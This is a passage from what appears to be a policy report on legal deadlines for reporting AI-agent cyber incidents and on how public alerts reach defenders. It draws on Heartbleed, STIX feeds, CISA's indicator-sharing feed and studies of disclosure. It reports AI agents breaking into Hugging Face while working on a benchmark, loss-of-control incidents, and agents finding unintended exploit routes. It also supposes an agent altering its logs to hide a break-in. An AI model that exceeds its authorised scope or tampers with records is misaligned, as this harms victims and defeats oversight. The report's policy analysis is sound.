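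None of the deadlines affects the 50 days before the developer notices, a gap much like the one in the Medicare portal breach. The Code does the most to address this gap, since its signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. But it doesn't specify how often they should search their own agents' records.

The answers could change with a few more facts:

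- **The agent altered its logs to hide the break-in.** The deception clause might then apply in both states. The developer would have to report by day 53 in New York and day 65 in California, if it accepted that the behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk.
- **A monitor flagged odd traffic on day 10, but nobody understood it until day 50.** New York's clock could start before day 50 if the developer already had enough facts for a reasonable belief. This also stops a developer from gaining time by putting off a formal decision. California's clock starts at discovery, which the law doesn't define. The EU's starts when the developer knows its model was involved, so day 50 seems the likeliest date.
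- **The server is in Spain.** The Code's reporting deadlines don't depend on where the victim is. But the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so a developer might argue that a small break-in in Brazil is outside its scope. It would be much harder to argue this about a Spanish company. Moving the server makes no difference in New York, where the law applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

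The EU deadline might add little in a prominent case like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders on 20 July 2026, so the five days would most naturally have run until 25 July, and OpenAI had already told the public by then. The rule would matter more for break-ins that nobody outside the developer has noticed.

### National standards in the United States

The Trump administration is considering a national approach. In October 2026, the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter includes a review of how the government receives reports of hacks and breaches, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force is also to recommend improvements to the federal response "under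 existing authorities". That limit probably rules out a new legal duty for AI developers, which would need an act of Congress. Officials told the Journal that the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risks.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* on 15 October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be in mid-February 2027 if the count began on that date, though it can get more time. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has already told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

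The task force discussed reporting on 12 November. According to an administration statement reported by CNA, Emil Michael, a vice chair and the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law on sharing threat information was due to expire a month later.

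CNA's account doesn't include a reporting deadline, a recipient for the reports or a definition of an incident, and it doesn't specify whether the standards would be binding. It also doesn't mention any plan to issue public warnings based on the reports. The administration may still add one, and the task force's report would be a natural place for it.

Four days after the meeting, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which rest on older and broader laws than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

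The complaint also alleges that OpenAI made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these figures, and a loss-of-control incident is not necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are right, officials knew of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been too minor to justify an alert, but other defenders had no way to judge that.

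A federal standard could replace much of the reporting to the states. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as SB 53's. The developer could then follow the federal rules, even if they didn't require a report to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time. If the federal standard provided only for confidential reports, both states could end up relying on a system that warns only the authorities receiving them.

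### The case for confidential reports

As in private sharing groups, a developer is likely to report sooner and in more detail if it knows the report will stay confidential. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may under-report if they fear exposing their intellectual property, and cite the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Their counterexample is European aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reports with non-punitive treatment of the people who make them, and requires authorities to remove identifying details.

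California's legislators gave a further reason for confidentiality in SB 53, writing that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response if it became public. That concern is fair while a flaw is unpatched or investigators are following an attacker.

Confidentiality doesn't remove the fear of punishment. The Code's signatories recognise that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Figures that OpenAI gave to investigators are now part of the public Californian case against it. Although OpenAI didn't provide them in a routine incident report, company lawyers may still advise other developers to volunteer less. The aviation model would address this fear better than secrecy alone, because it limits what the authority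 can do to the person who reports.

### A duty to publish a usable warning

If legislators keep reports secret to protect the public, they also need to make somebody responsible for using the reports for that purpose. Otherwise, an official may know from a report how an agent is getting into hospitals without anyone warning the next hospital.

The authorities may already be able to warn people. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the state doesn't have to release them on request, but the law doesn't expressly forbid the Office of Emergency Services from writing its own warning based on what it has learned. But the law lists who may receive the reports themselves (the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies), and a cautious official could read the list as complete. New York's law has a similar gap. Officials must consider trade secrets,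 and their power to publish is uncertain, so they will probably stay silent.

A legal duty to issue alerts would make the authority's choice easier. The law could give the authority two days from receiving a report to decide whether the same threat could affect other organisations. If so, the authority would publish a short alert that readers could act on, without naming the developer or the victim. If the authority needed to wait, it would record the reason and publish it later.

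The strongest objection is that developers would put less into their reports if they knew part of them would become public. Removing names may not reassure developers much, because so few companies build these models that readers could often guess which one was responsible. But the details that defenders need most, such as the addresses an agent used, are rarely trade secrets. The law could state in advance which parts the authority may publish, so that developers could be candid in the rest.

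An authority also needs staff who can turn a report into an alert. California's emergency office is used to warning people about wildfires and earthquakes, but New York chose a financial regulator, and the EU's AI Office mainly supervises AI models. For software flaws, according to Kennedys, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The warning goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team. This is more practical because such teams already publish alerts. A law on AI incidents could require that the same teams receive a copy of each report on the same day.

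## How earlier public warnings reached defenders

A legal duty to publish warnings would help only if defenders act on them. Public alerts about AI agents are probably too new for anyone to have properly measured whether defenders do. But researchers have run experiments with warnings about ordinary software flaws, and government auditors have examined a machine-readable feed of threat data.

### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

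On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned the public about attackers who were using AI to write scripts against Siemens industrial controllers (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) dates the warning 18 August, but NSA (2026) dated its press release the 19th.

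A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, sturdy computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves. According to the agencies, the attackers use internet scanning services to find controllers that anyone can reach online. They then use scripts disguised as monitoring software to read from and write to the controllers' memory. The agencies think the attackers are exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

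The advisory is a good recent example of how a government broadcasts a warning about attackers who use AI, though the case isn't quite an agent threat. AI helped write the tools, but the agencies don't describe a model choosing its next step during an attack.

The agencies labelled the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. They name six sectors as the main targets: critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The advisory is an eleven-page PDF that lists the affected controller models, behaviour to watch for and seven groups of protective measures. Its tables link the attack to eight techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, one of which covers the use of AI, and the defences to a companion catalogue, D3FEND.

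A water utility could act on this warning the morning after publication. It could block the controllers' network port at its outer firewall, check for a certain software library on computers where no engineer had installed it, and look for controller changes that no work order explained.

But the utility couldn't tell from the advisory whether these attackers had already accessed its systems. The advisory lists no internet addresses or file hashes and has no accompanying data file. It doesn't give the date the activity began or the date the agencies detected it, so the utility wouldn't know how far back to search, and outsiders can't calculate the delay before the warning. The agencies also don't identify the attackers or the AI model.

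Other organisations passed the warning on quickly. WaterISAC, the information-sharing center for American water utilities, posted its *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) before ten o'clock the next morning. Siemens cites the advisory in a security bulletin and invites customers to join a mailing list for updates. Neither step shows that anyone disconnected a controller because of the warning.

### A machine-readable entry in STIX and TAXII

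Seven agencies published the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it on 22 July. Unlike the August advisory, it lists 21 internet addresses that the attackers used and the months in which they used each one. Readers can download the indicators as STIX files.

Suppose the attackers used one address in May and June 2026. A simplified STIX entry for it could look like this, with a reserved address in place of a real one:

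| Field | Value | How security software can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Indicator | Treat the entry as something to look for |
| Pattern | Internet address equals 198.51.100.7 | Search network traffic and logs for the address |
| Valid from | 1 May 2026 | Start the log search at this date |
| Valid until | 30 June 2026 | Stop raising alarms about later traffic |
| Marking | TLP:CLEAR | Allow the entry to go to anyone |
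| Revoked | False | Discard the entry if the issuer changes this to "true" |

The proposed agent alert standard has no rule for withdrawing a mistaken alert. STIX partly solves this problem because it already lets an issuer withdraw an entry, but the recipient's software has to receive the change.

TAXII is a protocol for delivering such entries. A recipient's software regularly checks a TAXII server for anything new since its last request, so new entries and withdrawals arrive automatically. If an issuer only posts a file for download, as on the FBI's page, someone has to notice the file and load it.

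In July, when the update came out, the attackers were still using only 6 of the 21 addresses in the FBI list, and 13 had gone out of use by March. The agencies therefore offer the list for searching old logs, and advise readers to check an address before blocking it. The attackers had leased their servers from hosting companies, so an innocent customer may now be using an old address.

The update also dates each new or changed passage, so readers who acted on the April version can find the changes in a few minutes.

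### Heartbleed: publicity and direct notice

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts connections to many websites, disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed and released a fixed version. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. It became world news.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, found that all but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within 24 hours. Smaller sites were slower. Among the million most popular sites, 3 percent of those with encrypted connections were still vulnerable almost two months later.

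Publicity was much less effective at getting site owners to take the further step of replacing their secret keys, which attackers might have copied. Owners also needed a new certificate, the file that proves a site's identity. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10 percent replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. An issuer that wants readers to do two things should probably explain why the first isn't enough.

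The public's response was also mixed. A Pew Research Center poll of 1,501 American adults that month found that 39 percent had changed passwords or closed accounts, but 36 percent of internet users had not heard of the flaw (*Survey: 'Heartbleed' spooks 39 pct of Web surfers*, 2014).

Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a direct notice would add anything to the publicity. They scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and looked up each network's email address for abuse complaints. After excluding devices that their owners probably couldn't fix, they had 4,648 contacts. They split these randomly into two groups and emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May. Each email explained the flaw, listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide.

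After one day, 20.6 percent of the operators in the first group had begun patching, compared with 10.8 percent of the second group, which had not yet received emails. After eight days the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 percent, so direct notice increased the share by almost half. The second group caught up after it was emailed, and both groups levelled off at about 57 percent.

This is strong evidence that a direct notice speeds up repairs, because the operators who received one first were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence about the total number of repairs, because every operator got an email in the end, so the researchers had no comparison group to measure how many would eventually have acted without one. They also counted an operator as having acted if it had fixed at least one machine on its list, which overstates how many machines were safe.

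The most useful finding for alert writers is that the emails seem to have helped surveyed operators by identifying their vulnerable machines, not by telling them about the flaw. All seventeen operators who answered the survey already knew about Heartbleed. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they mostly answered that they didn't control those machines or that their own scans had missed them. But the survey covered only operators who had replied positively to the emails, and those who ignored the emails may have known less.

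The August 2026 advisory addresses a similar problem. It notes that owners may not realise their controllers are exposed if an outside firm manages them, and asks owners to forward the advisory to that firm. An owner would have much more reason to contact the firm after a notice naming the exposed controller than after a general warning.

### Later experiments with direct notices

In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues went on to study what makes a notice work. They notified thousands of organisations about several problems, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They varied the recipient, the level of detail and the language, and compared the results with those of organisations they had not contacted.

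Notices worked best when they went directly to the network's registered contact, instead of through a national CERT, and included the details in the message itself. Even then, most recipients did nothing, and many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem. Repeating the notice didn't help. Ten years later, American agencies are still asking operators to take industrial controllers off the internet, so another general warning will probably not persuade everyone either.

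*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes an experiment in which only 2,064 of 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites (5.8 percent) reached their recipients. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40 percent. After a month, 74.5 percent of the sites were still exploitable, and sending notices had worked only marginally better than sending none.

Those two figures suggest that finding working addresses would help more than writing better reports, because hardly anyone received a report, but two in five of those who read one fixed the problem. At a 40 percent success rate, the delivered reports would have led to roughly 830 fixes, out of almost 36,000 reports sent.

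The Heartbleed emails may have done better partly because the flaw was famous. Durumeric and colleagues asked whether the high response depended on its notoriety. A recipient could check their email against thousands of news stories, whereas a message from a stranger about an obscure flaw looks a lot like a scam. *Make notifications great again* lists distrust among the usual reasons for failure, along with messages that are misdirected, overlooked or misunderstood. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, add that site owners often don't think the problem is important.

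Even an issuer with a complete list of victims has a good reason to publish an alert, because each victim could look it up on the issuer's website and see that the private message they received was genuine.

A network provider can also quarantine a vulnerable machine, cutting it off until its owner fixes it, rather than rely on the recipient to act on a warning. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied this method in *Tell Me You Fixed It* because mass notices had produced disappointing results. A cloud provider could similarly cut off a server that an agent had taken over, although doing this to a hospital or water plant could do more harm than the agent.

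### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

During the pandemic, volunteers set up the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect and share signs of online attacks that exploited the crisis. The coalition had more than 4,000 members and published a free blocklist of malicious domains that anyone could load into a filter. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked the coalition to learn whether such a large collaboration would find more threats and whether free data would help defenders act.

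Many of the results were disappointing. The coalition mostly gathered data that security companies already had. It automatically checked new domains against existing detection services, and never added many of the domains that members submitted to its list. *Helping hands* reports that the checks kept false alarms low, but that the list shifted towards ordinary fraud such as phishing. Only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list related to COVID-19.

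The COVID-19 domains were a small part of the list but the most valuable, because about three-quarters of them were new to existing detection systems. At the time of listing, those systems had already detected 25.1 percent of the COVID-19 domains, compared with 58.4 percent of the whole list.

Agent alerts could easily have the same problem. If an issuer publishes an indicator only after several established services have confirmed it, its list will contain few false alarms and little that defenders don't already have. Those services are also likely to miss new kinds of attack. The issuer could instead publish unconfirmed indicators and label them clearly, so that defenders can use them to search logs but not to block traffic automatically.

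The study provides less evidence that free publication protected anyone, because a domain can be new to detection systems without any defender loading it into a filter.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

Since 2016, CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free machine-readable feed that delivers indicators and defensive measures in STIX over TAXII. It goes to federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners, who can also contribute their own. The software-readable half of the alert standard would need something close to AIS, but AIS's history isn't encouraging.

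The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited the feed in 2024. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that sharing had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. CISA blamed this partly on a federal partner that had stopped contributing over security concerns. The auditors criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. A follow-up audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives figures for later years.

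| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The feed's recovery in 2024 depended largely on one security platform, which joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the public collection. The earlier collapse also resulted from the loss of one contributor, a federal partner that had supplied about nine million indicators. A feed like this can seem healthy for years and then lose most of its content when one contributor decides to leave. An alert feed that relied on two or three AI developers would have the same weakness.

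The number of participants is a better sign of whether defenders want the service, and in 2024 it was 65 percent below its peak. But it understates the feed's reach, because an ISAC counts as one participant and may pass the data to hundreds of members. Running the feed costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. This could be good value if the feed prevents even a few serious break-ins, but the audits don't show whether it does.

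The auditors approached 135 participants, and only 10 answered, all of them private organisations. Those ten found the feed useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it were presumably less likely to reply.

Poor content may explain some of the lack of interest. DHS OIG (2020) found that CISA had made limited progress on improving the quality of the information, partly because few participants contributed and CISA had too few staff. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes complaints in a joint report by several inspectors general that everyone received "one all-inclusive feed", which made it hard to find relevant entries, and that the entries lacked context and timing information. Security products also supported the formats unevenly.

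An issuer could avoid the complaint about timing by filling in the date fields in STIX. But issuers can still leave those fields blank, or fail to explain why an address matters to a hospital.

### Too many alerts and false alarms

In 2024 the feed carried an average of about 28,000 new entries a day. No analyst can read that many, so recipients have to trust the issuer enough to let software process the entries. If the software blocks a supplier's website by mistake a few times, the staff may well switch off automatic blocking.

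Cybersecurity Dive (2026) covered a panel of three ISAC leaders at a security conference in San Francisco. Pam Lindemoen, chief security officer of the retail and hospitality ISAC, asked how the centers could use AI to share information faster "without it becoming noise". She warned that members would lose trust in a center if automation lowered the quality of what it shared, and she worried that AI analysis could make it hard to trace where threat data came from. John Denning, the security chief of the financial sector's ISAC, said the value lay in turning trust into action, and that his center focuses on advice members can implement.

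These are the views of senior people who send alerts, and they don't show how many alerts an analyst ignores on a normal day. The Heartbleed survey covered people who receive them, but only a few. Twelve of the 17 operators wanted notices about similar flaws in future, and two did not. Even busy staff may welcome another message if it concerns their own machines.

Recipients may still act on a warning that is handled automatically. In the Heartbleed experiment, 32 percent of the contacts whose systems sent an automated reply had begun patching after one day, and 75 percent after three weeks. More than three-quarters of all contacts never replied, yet 59 percent of these had begun patching after three weeks, so an issuer shouldn't take the lack of a reply as a sign that the warning failed.

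Behavioural warning signs can also cause false alarms. The August 2026 advisory suggests looking for activity outside working hours, but water plants run all night and their engineers sometimes work at night. The software library that the attackers used is open source, and legitimate monitoring tools may use it too. For this reason, the agencies recommend that operators first record what normal activity looks like. Unlike a large manufacturer, a small town's water department may not have anyone to do this.

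Failing to warn an affected organisation can be worse than warning an unaffected one. Because of a bug, the Heartbleed researchers' scanner reported some vulnerable servers as safe. The researchers estimated that it missed between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of vulnerable servers. They sent notices only about servers they knew to be vulnerable, so the bug misled nobody directly. But if an issuer announces that it has told everyone affected, the organisations it missed may stop checking their systems. An alert should describe how the issuer identified those affected and advise other organisations to check for themselves.

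### What carries over to agent threats

Most of this evidence concerns flaws that a patch could fix, or domains and addresses that stayed the same long enough to share. Heartbleed could also be detected remotely, so three weeks after its disclosure researchers could still scan the internet and list the vulnerable servers. Nobody can scan for organisations whose passwords an agent has stolen, so notifying them directly will often depend on the AI developer's own records.

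A bigger difference is how fast agents can attack. One day after the first Heartbleed emails, almost four in five recipients had not begun to patch. That delay was already a problem with Heartbleed, which remained dangerous for months, but an agent campaign like the one that hit about thirty AI companies in four days would be nearly over before most recipients acted. For such attacks, warning the companies that can cut off the agent is likely to prevent more harm than sending thousands of warnings to possible targets.

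Indicators may also expire sooner. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that conventional automated attacks repeat the same steps on every machine, so one patch or one shared signature can stop them all. They expect agents that adapt to each victim to remove this advantage. Some traces will probably last longer than others, because an agent can rewrite a script in seconds but needs money or stolen accounts to get new internet addresses. The people directing an agent may also keep addresses that still work, as the Iranian-affiliated group did with seven of its addresses from January 2025 to March 2026.

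The findings about people should carry over much better, because they don't depend on whether a person or an AI agent is attacking. Operators will still distrust unexpected emails, skip the second of two steps, and have machines they've forgotten or don't control.

The August advisory also shows how to reduce the dependence on traces. A utility that takes its controllers off the internet is much safer from whatever script the attackers' AI writes next. Replacing stolen access tokens works the same way. An agent alert should therefore begin with an action that still helps if the agent changes its methods, and then list the traces. Such actions can be slow, however. In SiliconANGLE, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo calls the pace of repairs in industrial systems "glacial", because operators have to negotiate maintenance windows and a machine that doesn't restart can be very expensive.

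### Choosing channels for an agent alert

Issuers should first send direct notice to anyone they know is affected, because direct notice has the best experimental support. The notice should put the instructions in the message itself and reach a person. A phone call could have prevented the delay before anyone read OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. AI developers could collect security contacts from business customers in advance, but their agents' victims are often not customers, so developers will also need help from national CERTs.

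Government agencies could notify owners directly more often in cases like the Siemens one. The attackers found exposed controllers through commercial scanning services, and an agency could use the same services to identify many of the owners. It would miss some controllers and write to some wrong addresses, but the other messages would each concern a machine the recipient has.

ISACs and CERTs are better suited to passing on a public alert than to replacing direct notice. They can translate it, explain it for their sector and send it from an address that members trust. When the agencies updated their advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers in July, WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026) went out the next day with advice for utilities. The American Hospital Association also posted the FBI advisory that day, although the agencies had not named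 health care as a target. An issuer can't plan for every useful relay like this, but publishing openly makes them possible.

Relays add a step at which a warning can be held up. The issuer should send the alert to ISACs and CERTs on the day of publication, without waiting for them to distribute it. It is also unclear how much sharing should go through one central body. MeriTalk's *GAO adds improving CISA info sharing to priority recs list* reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked CISA to assess whether its mix of centralised and federated methods is best, and whether to retire any of those methods.

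Open publication reaches organisations that are not on any contact list, and lets those who receive a private notice check that it is real. Publication alone will leave many people unprotected, as happened with Heartbleed despite worldwide news coverage. It works best if the page has a fixed address, dated changes and a subscription feed.

A machine-readable feed is worth adding because it takes little extra work once the issuer has organized its indicators. The data file for the July update on the Iranian-affiliated group was only about 30 kilobytes. For agent alerts, a short feed with an expiry date and a sentence of context for each entry would probably get more use than millions of entries without either.

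## What a public alert tells the attacker

The most serious objection to broadcasting alerts is that attackers can read them too, and may be able to use them faster than defenders. An agent could read an alert and change its behaviour within minutes, while a hospital may need days to approve a change to its firewall.

An alert could help attackers in three ways. The attacker it describes may change methods, other attackers may copy what worked, and readers may exploit a software flaw that the alert reveals. Each risk comes from a different part of the alert, so an issuer can often avoid one risk without withholding the whole alert.

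Most research on how attackers respond to public notices covers notices about software flaws, so it is only indirect evidence about threat alerts. Most attackers learn something new from a flaw notice, whereas an alert describes what at least one attacker is already doing. An alert that reveals no flaw will probably help attackers less than studies of flaw notices suggest.

### Attackers who change their methods

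There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly attacking agents adapt to a public alert. Mittelsteadt and colleagues forecast that they will adapt quickly, which is plausible. In Anthropic's Russian case, the agents found out from security products when to rebuild their malware, so a signature may stop being useful even if the issuer keeps it secret.

An attacker who adapts to an alert cancels most of its benefit but doesn't leave defenders much worse off than before. If the attacker moves to a new address an hour after publication, a company that blocked the old one is about as exposed as it was, and the attacker has had to spend time or money on the move. But the company may wrongly believe it is now protected, and investigators who were watching the old address lose track of the attacker.

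### Attackers who copy

Copying could do more damage than adaptation because it adds new attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers picked up 88 percent of newly public proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates an attack) within 48 hours, according to a CrowdStrike finding cited by SiliconANGLE.

The volume of public exploit material is also growing, though much of it is useless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck collected more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses of flaws in 2025, and had reviewed another 17,800 by mid-August 2026. The most common reason its researchers reject a GitHub entry is that it contains no exploit code. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for prominent flaws.

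An alert about an agent threat doesn't need to include working code. Anthropic's September report included snippets of malicious code and prompts, which are riskier to publish than its tables of addresses because attackers could copy them.

It is harder to tell how much attackers learn from a general description, such as Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because some would have had the same idea anyway. Criminals are already developing new attacks with AI. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a criminal group had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and planned to use it on a large scale. Google discovered this and told the tool's maker, and the flaw was then patched. The group's mistakes had probably already interfered with the attack.

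Many attacks offer other attackers little to copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* covers the security company Rapid7's analysis of break-ins it investigated in 2025. Intruders used a valid account without multi-factor authentication in 44 percent of cases and a software flaw in 25 percent. Other attackers would learn nothing new from an alert that an agent is trying stolen passwords.

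### Full and limited disclosure in 2006 and 2007

Some of the best evidence on how attackers respond to disclosure predates AI agents. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that went through limited disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, with flaws that went through full disclosure, where the finder tells everyone as quickly as possible.

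The researchers used alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack. According to a summary by Bhattacharya, the systems belonged to clients of a security company in 2006 and 2007, and the researchers combined the alerts with details of each flaw from the US National Vulnerability Database. In an article for LSE Business Review, the researchers say the log contained 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms.

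After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms. A firm that had not yet been attacked was also more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same with or without full disclosure, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham conclude from this that full disclosure also led defenders to protect themselves earlier, since attackers give up on methods that stop working.

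An unchanged total doesn't rule out greater damage, because a hundred attacks on a hundred firms may do much more damage than a hundred attacks on ten. The systems recorded attempts, so the study can't show how many firms suffered a break-in. These firms paid a security company to monitor them, and probably responded faster than a small organisation would. The people who found each flaw also chose how to disclose it, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw they published immediately.

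Full disclosure had a larger effect when more flaws were coming out, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. That could be a bigger problem now that disclosures have increased. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. It found that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

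Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that a patch for a flaw that was not yet public led to a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. An issuer that keeps a flaw secret until the patch is ready should therefore expect attackers to move quickly on the day of release. It should publish the details that day so that defenders know the patch is urgent.

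### Agents that receive a description of a flaw

In a 2024 study, an AI agent exploited far more software flaws when it was given their public descriptions. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in isolated copies of real software. With the descriptions, the agent exploited 13 of them (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 percent), though it correctly identified that flaw and four others.

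The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after the end of GPT-4's training data, so it was not simply remembering old attacks. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws in the test, even with the description. The test was small and covered only software that the researchers could reproduce, with nobody defending it.

Current models need less help. *ExploitGym* (2026) presents the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face. In its May results, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 real flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Agents also found attack routes that the benchmark's designers had not intended. Claude Opus 4.6 captured the target 36 times, but only 15 times by the intended route. Withholding one flaw therefore protects people less than it did in 2024, because a capable agent may find another.

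Precise information still helps attackers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on realistic networks, varied how much agents knew about flaws in web applications. Most agents improved substantially when they knew where a flaw was, while also knowing its type brought smaller and less consistent gains. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that detailed guidance generally raised success on known flaws, although some models succeeded with simple guidance after failing with a detailed write-up. Describing the type of weakness in an alert is therefore probably less risky than giving its exact location.

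Open-source software may be an exception. Willison (2026) relays a report by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. His website began receiving suspicious probes about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion. Madhavapeddy also showed that his own agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was, although one model refused the task and he used another. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that just a "rumour" of a security issue seems to be enough to find it.

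The test with his own agents is better evidence than the probes, because automated scanners visit websites all the time and the ten-minute interval could be a coincidence. Agents can also read the full code of an open-source project, which they usually can't do with a commercial product. But for open-source software, an issuer should assume that even a vague hint may help attackers until a fix is available.

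### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Several organisations measure the time between publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. Rapid7 has published figures for 2025 and newer ones, which Pogorelec (2026) covers in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. VulnCheck's figures appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* and in Poireault's (2026) *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* describes the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the interval using public data.

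| Who counted | Period | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 2025 | Median of 5 days from publication to CISA's list of exploited flaws, down from 8.5 | Attacks may begin before CISA lists a flaw |
| Rapid7 | July to September 2026 | 71% of exploitation began within a week | Leaves out flaws that nobody exploited |
| VulnCheck | 2025 | 28.96% of exploited flaws attacked on or before publication day | Some flaws were already public in another form |
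| VulnCheck | January to June 2026 | 23.43% attacked on or before publication day; median of 80 days | Covers half a year |
| Zero Day Clock | 2026 | Average of just over a day, down from nearly a year in 2021 | Slow cases from 2026 have not happened yet |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 0.23% of flaws published in 2026 exploited | Counts only attacks that someone observed |

The medians of 5 and 80 days probably differ because the companies count different flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers begin to use years after publication, which raises its median.

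The Zero Day Clock's trend is the most dramatic and the easiest to misread, because its steep fall is partly a result of counting too early. A flaw published in August 2026 can't yet have a delay of a year, and if attackers first use it in 2027, the average for 2026 will rise. The Zero Day Clock also carries a warning that its count of known exploited flaws uses the date a catalogue listed each one, which can be later than the first attack.

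Together, the figures suggest that attackers ignore most flaws but quickly exploit the ones they want. Help Net Security describes a case in which an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google's researchers think AI may be making it easier for attackers to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. However, VulnCheck found that a smaller share of flaws had been attacked by publication day in early 2026 than in 2025.

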